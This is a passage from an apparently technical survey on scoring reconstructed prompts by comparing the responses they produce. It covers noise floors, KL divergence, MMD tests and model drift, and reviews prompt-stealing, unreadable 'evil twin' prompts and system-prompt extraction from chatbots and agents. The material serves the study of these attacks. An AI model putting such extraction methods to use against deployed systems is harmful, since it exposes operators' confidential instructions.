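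The default sample is only three responses to each of two inputs, which leaves three pairs in each denominator. Suppose that in the solar panel example the similarity of a single pair has a standard deviation of 0.12. The average of three pairs then has a standard error of about 0.07, even if we treat the pairs as independent. Shifting the denominator by that much could move Candidate A's ratio from 0.70 to as low as 0.60 or as high as 0.85. Yang and colleagues tested 360 prompts from marketplaces, and averaging over that many removes most of this noise from comparisons between methods, but it doesn't make any one prompt's score reliable.

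Averaging the ratios also leaves a small upward bias, because a denominator that is too small raises the ratio by more than one that is too large by the same amount lowers it. For example, the midpoint between 0.60 and 0.85 is above 0.70. The bias becomes serious when the original responses score very low against each other, as they often do on BLEU, because the denominator is then close to zero. Averaging the numerators and denominators separately over all inputs, then dividing, avoids most of the bias.

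Yang and colleagues give the range of the score as 0 to 1, but the ratio exceeds 1 whenever the regenerated responses resemble the original ones more than the original ones resemble each other. This can happen by chance, and the original prompt, run again, would score above 1 about half the time. It can also happen systematically, when a reconstruction makes the model's responses less varied. Suppose the similarity is a cosine and each original response consists of a part that all of them share and a part of its own, at right angles to everything else. If two original responses have a cosine of 0.40, a response made up of the shared part alone has a cosine of $\sqrt{0.40}$, or 0.63, with each of them. A reconstruction that produced this response every time would score 0.63/0.40, or 1.58. Such a score is evidence that the two prompts behave differently, so evaluators shouldn't cut off scores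 at 1.

A ratio of 1 can also be misleading. If a reconstruction made the model repeat one typical original response every time, the average similarity to other original responses would be 0.40 and the ratio would be 1, even though the original prompt produces varied responses. The ratio doesn't reflect this lack of variety because the formula doesn't compare regenerated responses with one another.

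### The divergence between response distributions

An evaluator who can read the model's probabilities doesn't need a similarity measure at all. Melamed, McCabe and colleagues (2023), in *Prompts have evil twins*, measure how far apart two prompts are by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the distributions of responses that they lead to. Let $p^*$ be the original prompt, $p$ the reconstructed one, and $P(d \mid p)$ the probability that the target model gives to the response $d$ after the prompt $p$. Then

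$$d_{\mathrm{KL}}(p^* \,\|\, p) = \mathbb{E}_{d \sim P(\cdot \mid p^*)}\big[\log P(d \mid p^*) - \log P(d \mid p)\big]$$

No one can compute this average over every possible response, so Melamed and colleagues sample $n$ responses $d_1, \dots, d_n$ to the original prompt and estimate it by

$$\hat{d}_{\mathrm{KL}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[\log P(d_i \mid p^*) - \log P(d_i \mid p)\big]$$

For each sampled response, the evaluator feeds the target model the original prompt followed by the response and adds up the log-probabilities of the response's tokens. The evaluator then repeats this with the reconstructed prompt in place of the original and takes the difference between the two sums. The target model never generates a response to the reconstructed prompt.

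The KL divergence needs no separate correction for the noise floor. When the reconstruction is identical to the original, each response has the same log-probability under both prompts, so the estimate is exactly zero however varied the responses are. The second term of Hu and colleagues' formula for system prompts is the same quantity.

Melamed and colleagues used 100 responses per prompt. For the original "Name two ways to aerate soil.", GPT-4 read the responses and guessed "How can I aerate soil in my garden?", which has a divergence of 19.4. For "Offer an opinion on the problems that could arise from using AI.", its guess was "What are some issues that might be caused by the use of AI?", with 14.0. (Unreadable strings that they found by automatic search scored below 5 on both.)

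A divergence of 14.0 is hard to judge without knowing how long the responses are. If the logarithms are natural, a typical response to the original prompt is $e^{14}$, or about 1.2 million, times less probable under GPT-4's guess. But the divergence adds up over the tokens of a response. Over 100 tokens, 14.0 averages 0.14 per token, which makes each token only about 1.15 times less probable. An evaluator should report the length of the responses or the divergence per token, because raising the length limit can raise the total even when the prompts stay the same.

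The direction of the comparison also matters. The divergence is averaged over responses to the original prompt, so it heavily penalises a reconstruction that makes those responses unlikely but hardly penalises one that adds responses of another kind. Suppose a reconstruction behaves exactly like the original half the time and produces a poem the other half. Every original response is still at least half as probable as before, so the divergence is at most $\log 2$, or 0.69. That is about a twentieth of the score of GPT-4's sensible paraphrase about AI. Reading a few regenerated responses would expose the problem, as would measuring the divergence in the other direction, using responses sampled from the reconstruction.

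If the person making the reconstruction searched for a prompt that fits a particular set of responses, the divergence estimate needs a new set. A search can fit chance features of 100 particular responses, which would make the divergence measured on them too low.

The main obstacle is getting log-probabilities for a text the evaluator supplies, under two different prompts. Anyone who has the model's weights can compute these, but many services return only text. According to *A Training-free Method for LLM Text Attribution* (2025), Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude did not provide log-probabilities at the time. As a workaround, the paper describes sampling the next token many times at each position and using the share of samples that match the actual token as its probability. With 100 samples per position, a 100-token response would take 10,000 samples for each prompt. If the actual token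 never appears among the samples, its estimated probability is zero and its estimated log-probability is minus infinity.

### Comparing one response with one response

The closed-loop test that uses the least compute runs the reconstructed prompt once and compares the new response with the observed one. Suhail and colleagues do this for 100 test prompts and score the responses with the same six measures they use for the prompts.

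Rauba and colleagues explain that such a comparison is unreliable because each response is a single random draw, so a difference between the two may come from sampling rather than from the prompts. In the solar panel example, suppose again that the scores of single pairs are independent and roughly normal, with a standard deviation of 0.12. An evaluator who made one comparison for each candidate would then rank Candidate B above Candidate A about one time in five, even though A's average score is twice as high.

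Averaging over 100 test prompts reduces this noise enough to compare methods, but a single response per prompt still gives no noise floor. On Qwen3-0.6B, the regenerated responses in Suhail and colleagues' test have a BLEU score of 65 against the originals. If the original prompts would score 100 when run again, which is possible with very low randomness, the reconstructions fall well short. If they would also score 65, the reconstructions do as well as the original prompts. The results don't include a second run of the original prompts, so readers can't tell which case is closer to the truth. Measuring this would have taken 100 more queries, one for each original prompt.

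### Controls

Dividing by the noise floor sets the top of the scale to 1, but unrelated prompts still score above 0 because their responses are in the same language and come from the same model. Four control prompts provide reference points for interpreting a score. The numbers here are again invented, and the last column rescales each score so that the unrelated prompt gets 0 and the noise floor gets 1.

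| Prompt | Similarity to original responses | Ratio | Rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, run again | 0.39 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Human paraphrase | 0.36 | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Candidate A | 0.28 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Candidate B | 0.14 | 0.35 | 0.13 |
| Guess made without the response | 0.12 | 0.30 | 0.07 |
| Unrelated prompt | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.00 |

Running the original prompt again means collecting a second batch of responses and treating them as if they came from a reconstruction. The ratio should be close to 1, and its distance from 1 gives an idea of the error in the other ratios. A ratio well below 1 suggests that the service or the settings changed between batches.

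As with text similarity, the unrelated prompt can come from another item in the test set. A stricter version keeps the format and changes the subject, for example "List three risks of owning a horse in one sentence each." Comparing responses to this version shows how much of the similarity comes from the format alone. The control is especially important for measures that stay high whatever the prompt. In an experiment on six categories of marketplace prompts, Yang and colleagues found that asking GPT-3.5 to guess the prompt gave a structural score of 0.83, while the full PRSA method got 0.93. On the BLEU-based score, they got 0.40 and 0.75. Without the structural score of an unrelated prompt, nobody can tell whether 0.83 is a partial success or little better than an unrelated prompt would get.

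To produce the human paraphrase, someone reads the original prompt and writes the same request in other words. Its score is a realistic target for a reconstruction that captures the request. If a paraphrase gets a ratio of 0.90, requiring reconstructions to reach 0.95 would also test how closely they match the original's wording. Several paraphrases by different people are better than one, since some rewordings change the responses more than others.

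A person or a model makes the guess without the response, using only what an attacker would have known beforehand. In Yang and colleagues' scenario, that includes the category of the prompt, such as travel or email. For the solar panel prompt, the category might be "home energy" and the guess "Give me tips for saving energy at home." Comparing the reconstruction with this guess shows what the reconstruction method learned from the response. Candidate B's ratio of 0.35 is only 0.05 higher than the 0.30 for a guess made without the response.

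### Testing whether two sets of responses share a distribution

A ratio gives the size of a difference but not whether chance could explain it. Rauba and colleagues answer that with a permutation test:

1. Sample $k$ responses to each prompt.
2. Compute the similarity of every pair of original responses, and of every original response with every regenerated one.
3. Measure how far apart these two collections of similarities are. They use the Jensen–Shannon divergence and call the result $T_{\text{obs}}$.
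4. Mix all $2k$ responses, split them at random into two groups of $k$, and repeat steps 2 and 3 with these groups. Do this $B$ times.

If both prompts lead to the same distribution of responses, the real split is no different from a random one. The p-value is therefore roughly the share of random splits with a divergence at least as large as the real one:

$$\hat{p} = \frac{1 + \text{number of random splits with } T \ge T_{\text{obs}}}{1 + B}$$

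The random splits reuse the same responses, so they require no further model calls. Rauba and colleagues shuffle whole responses instead of similarity scores because scores that involve the same response are correlated.

The test has been used to compare responses to a healthcare question with and without an instruction to play a role. With GPT-4, "Act as a doctor" gave a divergence of 0.22, which was not statistically significant, and "Act as a comedian" gave 0.32, which was. An instruction to act as a robot from the future gave 0.15. A divergence of 0.2 can therefore arise when there is no detectable effect, so anyone who reports divergence as an effect size should also report the divergence between two runs of the original prompt.

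The number of responses limits the differences the test can detect. With three responses to each prompt, PRSA's default sample size, the six responses can be split into two groups of three in only 20 ways, so the p-value on a single input could not fall below 0.05 even if the two prompts had nothing in common. Ten responses to each allow 184,756 splits. An evaluator who tests many reconstructions also has to allow for false alarms. If 100 reconstructions all behaved exactly like their originals, about five would still fail at the 5% level. Rauba and colleagues suggest the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of tests and requires more responses to keep the same sensitivity.

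The Maximum Mean Discrepancy (MMD) is another statistic for the same purpose, and it fixes the weakness in PRSA's ratio. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, use it to check whether a service is running the model it advertises. For responses $y, y'$ to the original prompt and $\hat{y}, \hat{y}'$ to the reconstruction, and a suitable similarity function $k$, called a kernel, it is

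$$\text{MMD} = \mathbb{E}\big[k(y, y')\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[k(\hat{y}, \hat{y}')\big] - 2\,\mathbb{E}\big[k(y, \hat{y})\big]$$

The middle term is the similarity among regenerated responses, which PRSA's ratio leaves out. In the solar panel example, a reconstruction that behaves like the original has an MMD of 0.40 + 0.40 − 0.80 = 0. One that repeats a single ordinary response has an MMD of 0.40 + 1.00 − 0.80 = 0.60, although both have a ratio of 1. Shuffling the responses gives a p-value, as before.

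The choice of kernel determines which differences the test can detect. Gao and colleagues count the positions at which two responses have the same token. This works well for detecting small changes to a model, but a regenerated response with one extra word at the start would match almost nowhere, so an embedding similarity is probably better for comparing responses from reconstructed prompts. For agents, which can call tools such as a search engine, *AgentProv* (2026) uses a kernel that is 1 if two samples come from the same request and choose the same type of tool action, and 0 otherwise. The MMD is then the sum of the squared differences between the frequencies of these choices. The same kernel could be used to test a reconstructed system prompt for an agent, regardless of how the agent words its messages.

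All these tests check whether two distributions are identical, and with enough responses they will nearly always detect a difference between two different prompts. In *Testing for LLM response differences*, Acharyya, Priebe and Helm (2025) asked Llama-3-8B-Instruct whether the statistician R. A. Fisher was great, using two versions of the question that most readers would consider the same. They collected 168,700 answers to each version, and 87.0% were yes for one and 94.8% for the other. They describe the versions as differing only in whether the initials have full stops, but the caption to their results also has "a great man" in place of "great", so the full stops may not explain the whole gap. By a standard calculation, about 210 answers to each version would be enough to detect a gap of this size four times out of five.

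Their solution is to compare the new prompt with a whole set of prompts that the evaluator considers equivalent to the original. Let $\hat{p}_j$ be the share of yes answers to the $j$-th prompt in the set and $\hat{p}'$ the share for the prompt under test. The test statistic is the distance to the nearest member of the set,

$$T = \min_j |\hat{p}_j - \hat{p}'|$$

and the prompt fails only if $T$ exceeds a threshold. Human paraphrases of the original could make up this set. Adding more of them makes the test more lenient, partly because a bad estimate for any one of them may happen to fall close to $\hat{p}'$. Acharyya and colleagues derive how to divide a fixed number of queries between more paraphrases and more answers to each, but only for yes-or-no answers. For longer responses, an evaluator can at least check whether the reconstruction's score falls within the range of the paraphrases'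 scores.

Passing any of these tests does not show that a reconstructed prompt is equivalent to the original. Rauba and colleagues interpret a pass to mean that the test detected no shift in meaning under the chosen similarity measure, and a test with few responses will miss even large shifts.

### When the target model has changed

A closed-loop test assumes that the same model produced both sets of responses, which is hard to guarantee on a commercial service. Providers can store a model's weights at lower precision to save money (quantization), add a hidden statistical watermark to its responses or train it further, all without telling anyone. In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 services that offered four Llama models and found that 11 produced responses with a different distribution from those produced by the weights Meta had released. Some differed more from Meta's version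 than a different model would have.

The same method can show whether a service has changed during an evaluation. The evaluator saves responses to a fixed set of prompts at the start, runs the same prompts again at the end and compares the two batches of responses. In Gao and colleagues' simulations, the method detected quantized and watermarked models with a median probability of 77%, using an average of ten responses to each of 25 prompts. Each of their audits of a real service cost less than a dollar. If the check fails, the evaluator should rerun both the original prompt and the reconstruction. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) reports that the MMD between two instances of the same model can be quite large even at a reputable provider, so the noise floor and the reconstruction's score should come from the same service.

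Evaluators who have their own copy of the model can use more sensitive checks. The test in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) needs only one response per prompt from the service. As *DiFR* (2025) describes it, the evaluator ranks that response among about 100 from the local copy, and if the models are the same, every rank is equally likely. *DiFR* contrasts such tests with checks that use a shared seed, the number that starts the random number generator. With the same seed, two copies of a model should choose the same token at almost every step, so a difference between the models is much less likely to go undetected.

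If the provider has withdrawn the model, the evaluator can run the original and reconstructed prompts on a substitute, but the result then applies to the substitute. Differences between the old model's saved responses and the substitute's responses to the reconstructed prompt reflect both the change of prompt and the change of model. Running the original prompt on the substitute separates the two effects. If those responses have a similarity of 0.25 to the saved ones, compared with 0.40 when the same prompt was rerun on the old model, then 0.25 is about the best score to expect from any reconstruction run on the substitute.

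### Text that the evaluator cannot see

The user's prompt is often only part of what the model received. On a chat website, a hidden system prompt may have shaped the response's length, tone or format, and the same user prompt sent directly to the model will get a different kind of response. The simplest remedy is to run both the original and the reconstructed prompt through the same website. But if the reconstruction includes some of the hidden instructions, the model will receive those twice. For example, "In a friendly tone, list three risks of home solar panels" may be the best explanation of a response even if the friendly tone came from the system prompt.

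Tools and retrieval (looking up documents and adding them to the prompt) make responses depend on the outside world. If a model searched the web before answering in March, the same prompt may get a different answer in June because the search results have changed. An evaluator who controls the system can save the results and supply them to every run. If an agent chooses its own searches, a different prompt may lead to a search with no saved result, so the evaluator needs a frozen copy of the whole document collection.

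Earlier conversation has the same effect. The prompt "Make it shorter" makes sense only after the text it refers to. The evaluator should run both prompts after the same saved conversation. If the reconstruction restates the earlier text, the evaluator should also test it separately without the conversation.

### Variation at temperature 0

Setting the temperature to 0 lowers the noise floor but does not remove it, because of rounding. Computers round the result of each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. Servers process requests from many users in batches, and the size of the batch can change the order. *The Token Not Taken* (2026), following Thinking Machines Lab, explains that the calculation may be perfectly repeatable for a given batch, but users can't control which batch their request ends up in. The difference usually changes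 nothing, but *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains that it can change which token comes first when the two highest scores are close. Every later token depends on that choice, so the rest of the response may be completely different.

*Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) tested one prompt on Qwen3-8B by running it by itself, in batches of 8, 32 and 128 copies, and in a mixed batch of 128 requests. The response from the batch of 8 differed from token 58 onwards, and the other four were identical. Changing only the batch can therefore change the response, though one prompt cannot show how often this happens.

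Fixing the seed does not solve the problem, because the seed controls only the random choice of tokens. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) makes this point for temperature 0, where no token is chosen at random. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) notes that the rounding also affects the probabilities themselves. It may therefore matter at higher temperatures too. This is a reason to compute the log-probabilities for the KL estimate on the same machine and with the same batch size under both prompts.

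Temperature 0 would not be a good general setting for a closed-loop test even if it were perfectly repeatable. Gao and colleagues object that it checks only whether the most likely tokens agree, while people often use models at higher temperatures. If one prompt gets a yes 55% of the time and another 95% of the time, both always get a yes at temperature 0, so the test misses the difference. It may also exaggerate a small difference. When two tokens are nearly tied, prompts with almost the same distribution may have different most likely tokens and produce responses that look unrelated. The test should use the temperature at which people will run the prompt. If that is 0, the original prompt still needs several runs.

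## Where text scores and response scores disagree

Few studies score the same reconstructed prompts both by comparing their text with the original prompts and by re-running them. In the most direct comparison for language models, the method whose prompts were least similar to the originals produced the responses most similar to the original responses. Studies of unreadable prompts and of image generators show how this can happen.

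### Five systems scored both ways

Suhail and colleagues compared PTP, their method of training a model on reversed text, with four other systems. Each system reconstructed 100 prompts from the responses of the target model, the chat version of Qwen3-0.6B. The prompts came from ShareGPT, a collection of conversations between users and GPT models. The researchers then ran each reconstructed prompt through the target model and compared the new response with the original one.

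Three of the other systems are versions of output2prompt (O2P) with different training data. O2P-1 was trained on 30,000 general instructions and then on 400 ShareGPT prompts, O2P-2 only on the general instructions, and O2P-3 only on the ShareGPT prompts. The last system is a version of RPE that improves its candidates with a genetic algorithm.

| System | Cosine, prompts | Cosine, responses | ROUGE-L, prompts | ROUGE-L, responses |
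|---|---|---|---|---|
| PTP | 86.1 | 88.1 | 67.0 | 71.4 |
| O2P-1 | 89.4 | 86.2 | 69.9 | 64.2 |
| O2P-2 | 87.7 | 83.8 | 64.3 | 57.2 |
| O2P-3 | 87.0 | 70.6 | 64.9 | 47.0 |
| RPE | 65.3 | 88.8 | 11.9 | 34.4 |

By cosine similarity of the prompts, O2P-1 comes first and RPE last, more than 20 points behind the rest. By cosine similarity of the responses, RPE comes first, PTP rises from fourth to second, and the three O2P versions take the last places. (Only the order within a column means anything here. Prompts are short and responses are long, so 86 for a pair of prompts and 88 for a pair of responses are not on the same scale.)

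The top three response scores are too close to rank. PTP's response cosine is 88.1 ± 1.9, for example, and O2P-1's is 86.2 ± 1.0. Suhail and colleagues don't define the ± figures, but those for PTP and O2P are about the size of standard errors for 100 prompts. RPE's ± 9.4 is too large to be a standard error for 100 cosines and is probably a standard deviation. But chance is unlikely to explain RPE's move from a distant last place to a tie for first, or O2P-3's fall.

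Re-running reconstructed prompts can reveal differences between systems that text scores miss. O2P-3's cosine is 2.4 points below O2P-1's on prompts but 15.6 points below on responses. O2P-2 and O2P-3 are within one point of each other on all six text measures that Suhail and colleagues computed, yet O2P-2 leads on responses by 13 points of cosine and 10 of ROUGE-L.

The spread of O2P-3's response scores suggests that a minority of its prompts failed badly. A standard error of 2.7 over 100 prompts implies a standard deviation of 27, compared with about 10 for O2P-1. For example, 78 responses scoring about 85 and 22 scoring about 20 would produce both O2P-3's average and its spread. A model trained on only 400 prompts may sometimes get the general form of a request right but the subject wrong, which would lower the text score slightly and the response score a lot.

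Suhail and colleagues also used the PTP model trained on Qwen3-0.6B to reconstruct prompts from GPT-4o responses, then ran the reconstructed prompts through GPT-4o. BERTScore F1 was 82.3 for the prompts and 84.5 for the responses. The prompt score was slightly higher than the 80.7 PTP got on Qwen3, although PTP recovered far less of the exact wording from GPT-4o. Either the loss of exact wording barely affected BERTScore or the two experiments computed it differently.

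### What PTP's response scores leave open

Suhail and colleagues conclude from histograms that even when PTP gets the wording wrong, its prompt leads to a very similar response. PTP's prompt scores form two groups, a large one near perfect and a smaller one spread over lower values, while its response scores lie closer to the top. But separate histograms don't show which responses came from the badly reconstructed prompts. On the two strictest measures, responses also score slightly lower on average than prompts.

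A rough calculation from the averages suggests instead that PTP's high response score comes largely from the prompts it recovered, and that the responses change considerably for the prompts it missed. This assumes that PTP recovered 60 of the 100 prompts word for word and that each of those reproduced its original response exactly. The second assumption is plausible if the target model ran with little randomness, and exact-match scores are in fact nearly as high for responses (62) as for prompts (65). The other 40 responses must then have a mean cosine of about 70 and a mean ROUGE-L of about 29 to produce the reported averages. RPE, which matched almost none of the original wording, averaged 89 and 34. If PTP recovered 50 prompts, the mean cosine of the rest rises only to 76.

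The "exact" column can't be a true exact-match rate, because it is higher than token F1 for all five systems, on both prompts and responses. On prompts, for example, PTP scores 65 on "exact" and 64 on token F1. O2P-1's token F1 of 21 on prompts is also too low for its ROUGE-L of 70, because two texts can't have more tokens in the same order than they have in common. Both mismatches would make sense if the "exact" and F1 columns compare tokens position by position. One extra word at the start of a prompt would then sharply lower both scores but barely affect ROUGE-L. PTP's clear lead over O2P-1 on BLEU (63 against 41) does not depend on these columns.

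A cosine of 89 between responses is also hard to interpret without a baseline, and Suhail and colleagues report no scores for unrelated prompts. One of their side experiments suggests a rough baseline. When they built PTP on T5, an older type of model, it recovered almost nothing of the original prompts, with a BLEU score of 2.7 and a ROUGE-L of 12.6. The responses to those reconstructions still had a cosine of 59 with the original responses. If 59 counts as 0 and 100 as 1, RPE scores 0.73 and O2P-3 only 0.28. Unrelated prompts would probably score below 59, since even a poor reconstruction may pick up the topic.

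Examples from Suhail and colleagues show that responses can look similar because the prompts share a topic, even when the questions differ. One original prompt asks whether it is appropriate to coordinate pricing with competitors. PTP's reconstruction asks how a product that is "double-crossing a new venture with a supplier" could have an easier time on the market, and the target model replies with advice on diversifying suppliers and analysing competitors' prices. Suhail and colleagues describe this response as closely aligned with the original. Both responses are numbered lists about business and pricing, but the second doesn't answer the user's question. In the GPT-4o test, the original prompt asks how to contact competitors to find out their pricing strategies, and GPT-4o warns that doing so directly may break antitrust law. The reconstructed prompt asks about pricing trends and market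 share, and the response no longer includes the warning. A control prompt that asks a different question on the same topic would show how much of the similarity could come from the topic alone.

RPE's response score has an extra advantage because its search keeps the candidates whose outputs best match the observed response, and Suhail and colleagues then compare its regenerated response with that same observed response. Part of the 88.8 therefore reflects selection, and only new responses to the original prompt would show how much. RPE's low ROUGE-L and BLEU on responses (34 and 14) are also hard to interpret. Two ordinary answers to the same question may share no more words than that, and without a second run of the original prompts there is no noise floor for comparison.

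The test also uses only 100 short prompts and a model with 0.6 billion parameters, so the ranking may not hold for long prompts or larger models. Within the study, changing the training data changed the pattern. When Suhail and colleagues fine-tuned PTP on general instructions and tested it on ShareGPT, its BLEU score was 26 for prompts and 13 for responses.

### Unreadable prompts that work

Melamed and colleagues provide the clearest case of prompts that look different but produce similar responses. They sampled 100 responses from Vicuna-7B, an early open chat model, for each of 100 prompts from Alpaca, a public set of instructions. They then looked for other prompts that made those responses probable. An automatic search often produced garbled strings, which they call evil twins. For "Describe the star formation process.", GPT-4 read the responses and guessed "What leads to the creation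 of new stars?", which has a KL divergence of 16.3 from the original. The search found a garbled string containing "of stars efect", with a divergence of 4.4.

For the prompt asking for an opinion on the problems of using AI, the figures were 14.0 for GPT-4's fluent paraphrase and 4.3 for the garbled string. If the logarithms are natural, a typical response to the original prompt is about 16,000 times more probable under the string than under the paraphrase, but still about 70 times less probable than under the original. Calling the string a "twin" therefore exaggerates the similarity.

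Melamed and colleagues counted how often each method's prompt had the lower divergence. A search that started from arbitrary tokens beat GPT-4's guess on 54% of prompts, and one that started from GPT-4's guess beat it on 92%. A high figure is expected in the second case, because a search for lower divergence should rarely end up worse than where it began. Rewarding readable text reduced the 92% to 81%. The original prompt beat every method at least 99% of the time.

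GPT-4 was at a disadvantage in this comparison. The researchers asked it for five brief prompts and used one at random, while the search minimised the same divergence used to pick the winner. The win rates are therefore weak evidence of which method reconstructs prompts best. The individual examples show that a prompt does not have to be readable to produce much the same responses, and the win rates matter less for that question.

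In the full results, the divergence also varies among fluent prompts with nearly the same meaning. For the original prompt "Compare and contrast active listening and regular listening," the guess "What is the difference between active and regular listening?" had a divergence of 5.3, and "In what ways does active listening differ from regular listening?" had 11.1. For "When were atomic weapons first used?", the guesses ranged from 6.3 ("Describe the first instance when atomic weapons were used") to 28.3 for one that asked for an account of the bombing of Hiroshima. A likely reason is that the divergence counts every change in the probable wording, including changes to the response's opening and length. Some of those changes might not matter to readers and might barely affect an embedding of the whole response. Whether text and response scores disagree therefore depends on the response measure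 as well as on the prompts.

To test whether the strings work elsewhere, Melamed and colleagues ran them on 14 models and had GPT-4 rate from 1 to 3 how well each response answered the original prompt. The top rating went to 75% of responses from Gemini Pro, 62% from GPT-4 and 36% from Claude 3 Haiku, all from 2023 or early 2024. It went to 71% from Vicuna-7B, the model for which the search had optimised the strings. This rating is a looser test than the divergence, since a response can answer a question well without resembling the original response. The results also don't include ratings for the original prompts, so it is unclear how many of the poor responses the strings caused.

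The Pythia models are a family of open models that differ only in their number of parameters. Strings found on larger Pythia models worked well on smaller ones, but strings found on the smallest did badly on the largest one tested. Their average divergence rose from 13 on the model with 70 million parameters to 28 on the one with 6.9 billion. A response score from one model is therefore weak evidence about another.

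In *Evil twins are not that evil*, Rakotonirina, Kervadec and colleagues (2024) studied which tokens matter in 208 such strings, each ten tokens long. Each string made Pythia-6.9B produce exactly the same short continuation as a natural text did. In 73% of the strings, they could delete at least one token without changing the continuation, and those strings lost 2.6 tokens on average. The last token almost always mattered and usually led naturally into the continuation. Of the other tokens, some were fillers that many unrelated tokens could replace, and some were keywords that only a few related ones could, such as "Irish" for "Ireland". The four researchers, who could see the continuation, also marked the tokens that seemed important to them. The marked tokens had a median of 2 possible substitutes, compared with 15 for the others.

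Melamed and colleagues found less redundancy. When they replaced single tokens with a placeholder for an unknown word, the effect of garbled strings generally changed more than that of natural prompts. The two results are compatible, since a deletion can leave the most likely continuation intact and still shift the probabilities used to calculate the divergence. They also come from different models. *Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs* (2025) supports the idea that keywords account for much of a prompt's effect, concluding that models filter out the noise in unreadable text and infer the meaning from the remaining words.

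An unreadable reconstruction may still contain information. An investigator could learn the topic from the word "stars" in the string for star formation, but not whether the user asked for a description, a cause or a list. The string would also be useless as evidence of what the user wrote.

### Image generators

People who reconstruct prompts for image generators have compared text and response scores for longer, because many of them care more about getting the picture than the prompt. In *Prompt Recovery for Image Generation Models*, Williams, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2024) tested seven methods on 100 user-written prompts for Stable Diffusion, an open image generator. They made ten images from each original prompt, reconstructed a prompt from each image, and made two new images from each reconstruction.

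They compared the two collections of images with FID and KID, which measure how far apart the collections are in features extracted by a neural network. Lower values mean more similar images. KID is a version of the Maximum Mean Discrepancy, so two collections from the same prompt should score about zero. The table shows the three methods with the best image scores. PRISM has a language model revise its guesses over several rounds, BLIP-2 writes ordinary captions, and PEZ searches for tokens and produces mostly unreadable strings.

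| Prompt | Readable | Text cosine | FID | KID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, run again | yes | 1 | 209.8 | −0.001 |
| PRISM | yes | 0.440 | 262.0 | 0.0385 |
| BLIP-2 | yes | 0.397 | 270.1 | 0.0489 |
| PEZ | no | 0.346 | 280.4 | 0.0482 |

PEZ's strings do about as well as BLIP-2's fluent captions on KID and slightly worse on FID, so an unreadable prompt can compete with a readable one here too. But the measures mostly agree. PRISM leads on all three, and Williams and colleagues describe the rankings as consistent. The first row also shows why a noise floor matters. The original prompts score an FID of 210 against themselves, probably because the collections are so small, so an FID of 262 is not as bad as it looks.

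The searches in this study didn't generate images as they went, because that would have taken too long. Most of them instead maximised the similarity between the prompt and the original image according to CLIP, a model that gives texts and images comparable embeddings. The resulting prompts scored higher than the original prompts, yet the captioner and PRISM, with lower CLIP scores, led to images closer to the originals. If a reconstruction outscores the original prompt on some measure, a higher score on that measure doesn't necessarily mean a better reconstruction. Including the original prompt in every comparison would show when this happens.

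Ye and colleagues, who reconstruct prompts for both text and image models, report what looks like a much larger disagreement. They trained versions of their method with different rewards and tested them on captions from the MS-COCO photograph collection. The version rewarded for BLEU had a BERTScore F1 of 0.971 on prompts, and its images had a CLIP similarity of 0.844 to the originals. For the version rewarded for cosine similarity, the scores were 0.595 and 0.842. At face value, the second version's prompts were far worse, but its images were about as close to the originals.

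However, the 0.595 seems more likely to be an error in the table than a real drop in text similarity. PEZ's gibberish scored 0.802 on the same dataset, and the published examples from the cosine version are fluent and close to the original prompts. For "A red motorcycle parked on a brick street", it produced "A red motorcycle parked in front of a brick building".

A smaller gap in the same study is more credible. On prompts written for Stable Diffusion, Ye and colleagues' main method had a BERTScore F1 of 0.932 and an image similarity of 0.811. An earlier method, PromptStealer, had 0.853 and 0.806, so its clearly worse prompts led to nearly the same image score. But PEZ was worse on both, with 0.792 and 0.689, so some of a prompt's wording does affect the images. In one of Ye and colleagues' examples, leaving out the name of the artist Greg Rutkowski substantially changed the picture's style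 and content, even though most of the prompt's description remained.

These image scores lack a baseline showing how the original prompts would score if run again. Ye and colleagues say they left image similarity out of the reward because the same prompt can produce very different pictures, which would make training unstable. That variation also affects the evaluation. If the original prompts would score about 0.81 when run again, then both their method and PromptStealer have reached the ceiling, and the measure can't separate them.

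Image generators offer a way around this problem. A seed determines the random noise from which a picture starts, and the same prompt normally produces the same picture when the seed and settings are the same. *Prompt Pirates Need a Map* (2025) renders the original and reconstructed prompts with one shared seed, so any difference between the pictures comes from the prompts. However, a change of wording may matter more with some seeds than with others. Averaging over several shared seeds would still isolate the effect of the prompts, and the result would depend less on the choice of seed.

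Methods that search with the image generator itself face the same objection as RPE. *PROMPTMINER* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports an image similarity of up to 0.958 and a text similarity of up to 0.751, on generators that include the newer FLUX.1 and Stable Diffusion 3.5. The method generates an image from each candidate prompt and keeps the candidates whose images are closest to the target by CLIP similarity. The 0.958 is also a CLIP similarity, so it shows that the search succeeded on the measure it was optimizing. A different image measure or a fresh set of images from the original prompt would be a fairer test of equivalence.

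### System prompts for chatbots and agents

How closely the two scores move together also depends on what the target system does. In a November 2026 study, Li and colleagues tested their method for extracting system prompts on a chatbot based on GPT-4o and on six agents that operate phones, websites and computers. Compared with earlier methods, it raised fidelity (the similarity of the prompts) by an average of 12.5% on the chatbot and 12.2% on the agents. Functionality (the similarity of the responses to normal queries) rose by 2.3% on the chatbot and 34.3% on the agents.

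Nearly equal gains in text similarity came with very different gains in response consistency. One possible reason is that a chatbot answers many ordinary questions in much the same way regardless of its system prompt, so a better reconstruction helps little. An agent depends on its system prompt for the names of its tools and the order of its steps, so recovering those details can change what it does. The percentages are averages over several measures and should not be read as points on one scale. GPT-4o is well behind the best models of late 2026, which may follow long system prompts more closely.

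### Reading the two scores together

An evaluator can compare a reconstructed prompt's text and response scores to work out what went right or wrong. The comparison has to be prompt by prompt, because an average of 0.8 on both scores could come from the same good reconstructions or from different ones. A scatter plot of text similarity against response consistency, with one point per prompt, shows which is the case.

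The controls should define "high" and "low" scores. A response score is high if it falls within the range of scores for human paraphrases of the original prompt, and low if it is no better than the score for a prompt with the same format but a different subject. A text score is low if it is no better than the score for the best constant guess. Many prompts will fall in between. The table gives a clear example of each combination, mostly from the solar panel prompt ("List three risks of home solar panels in one sentence each").

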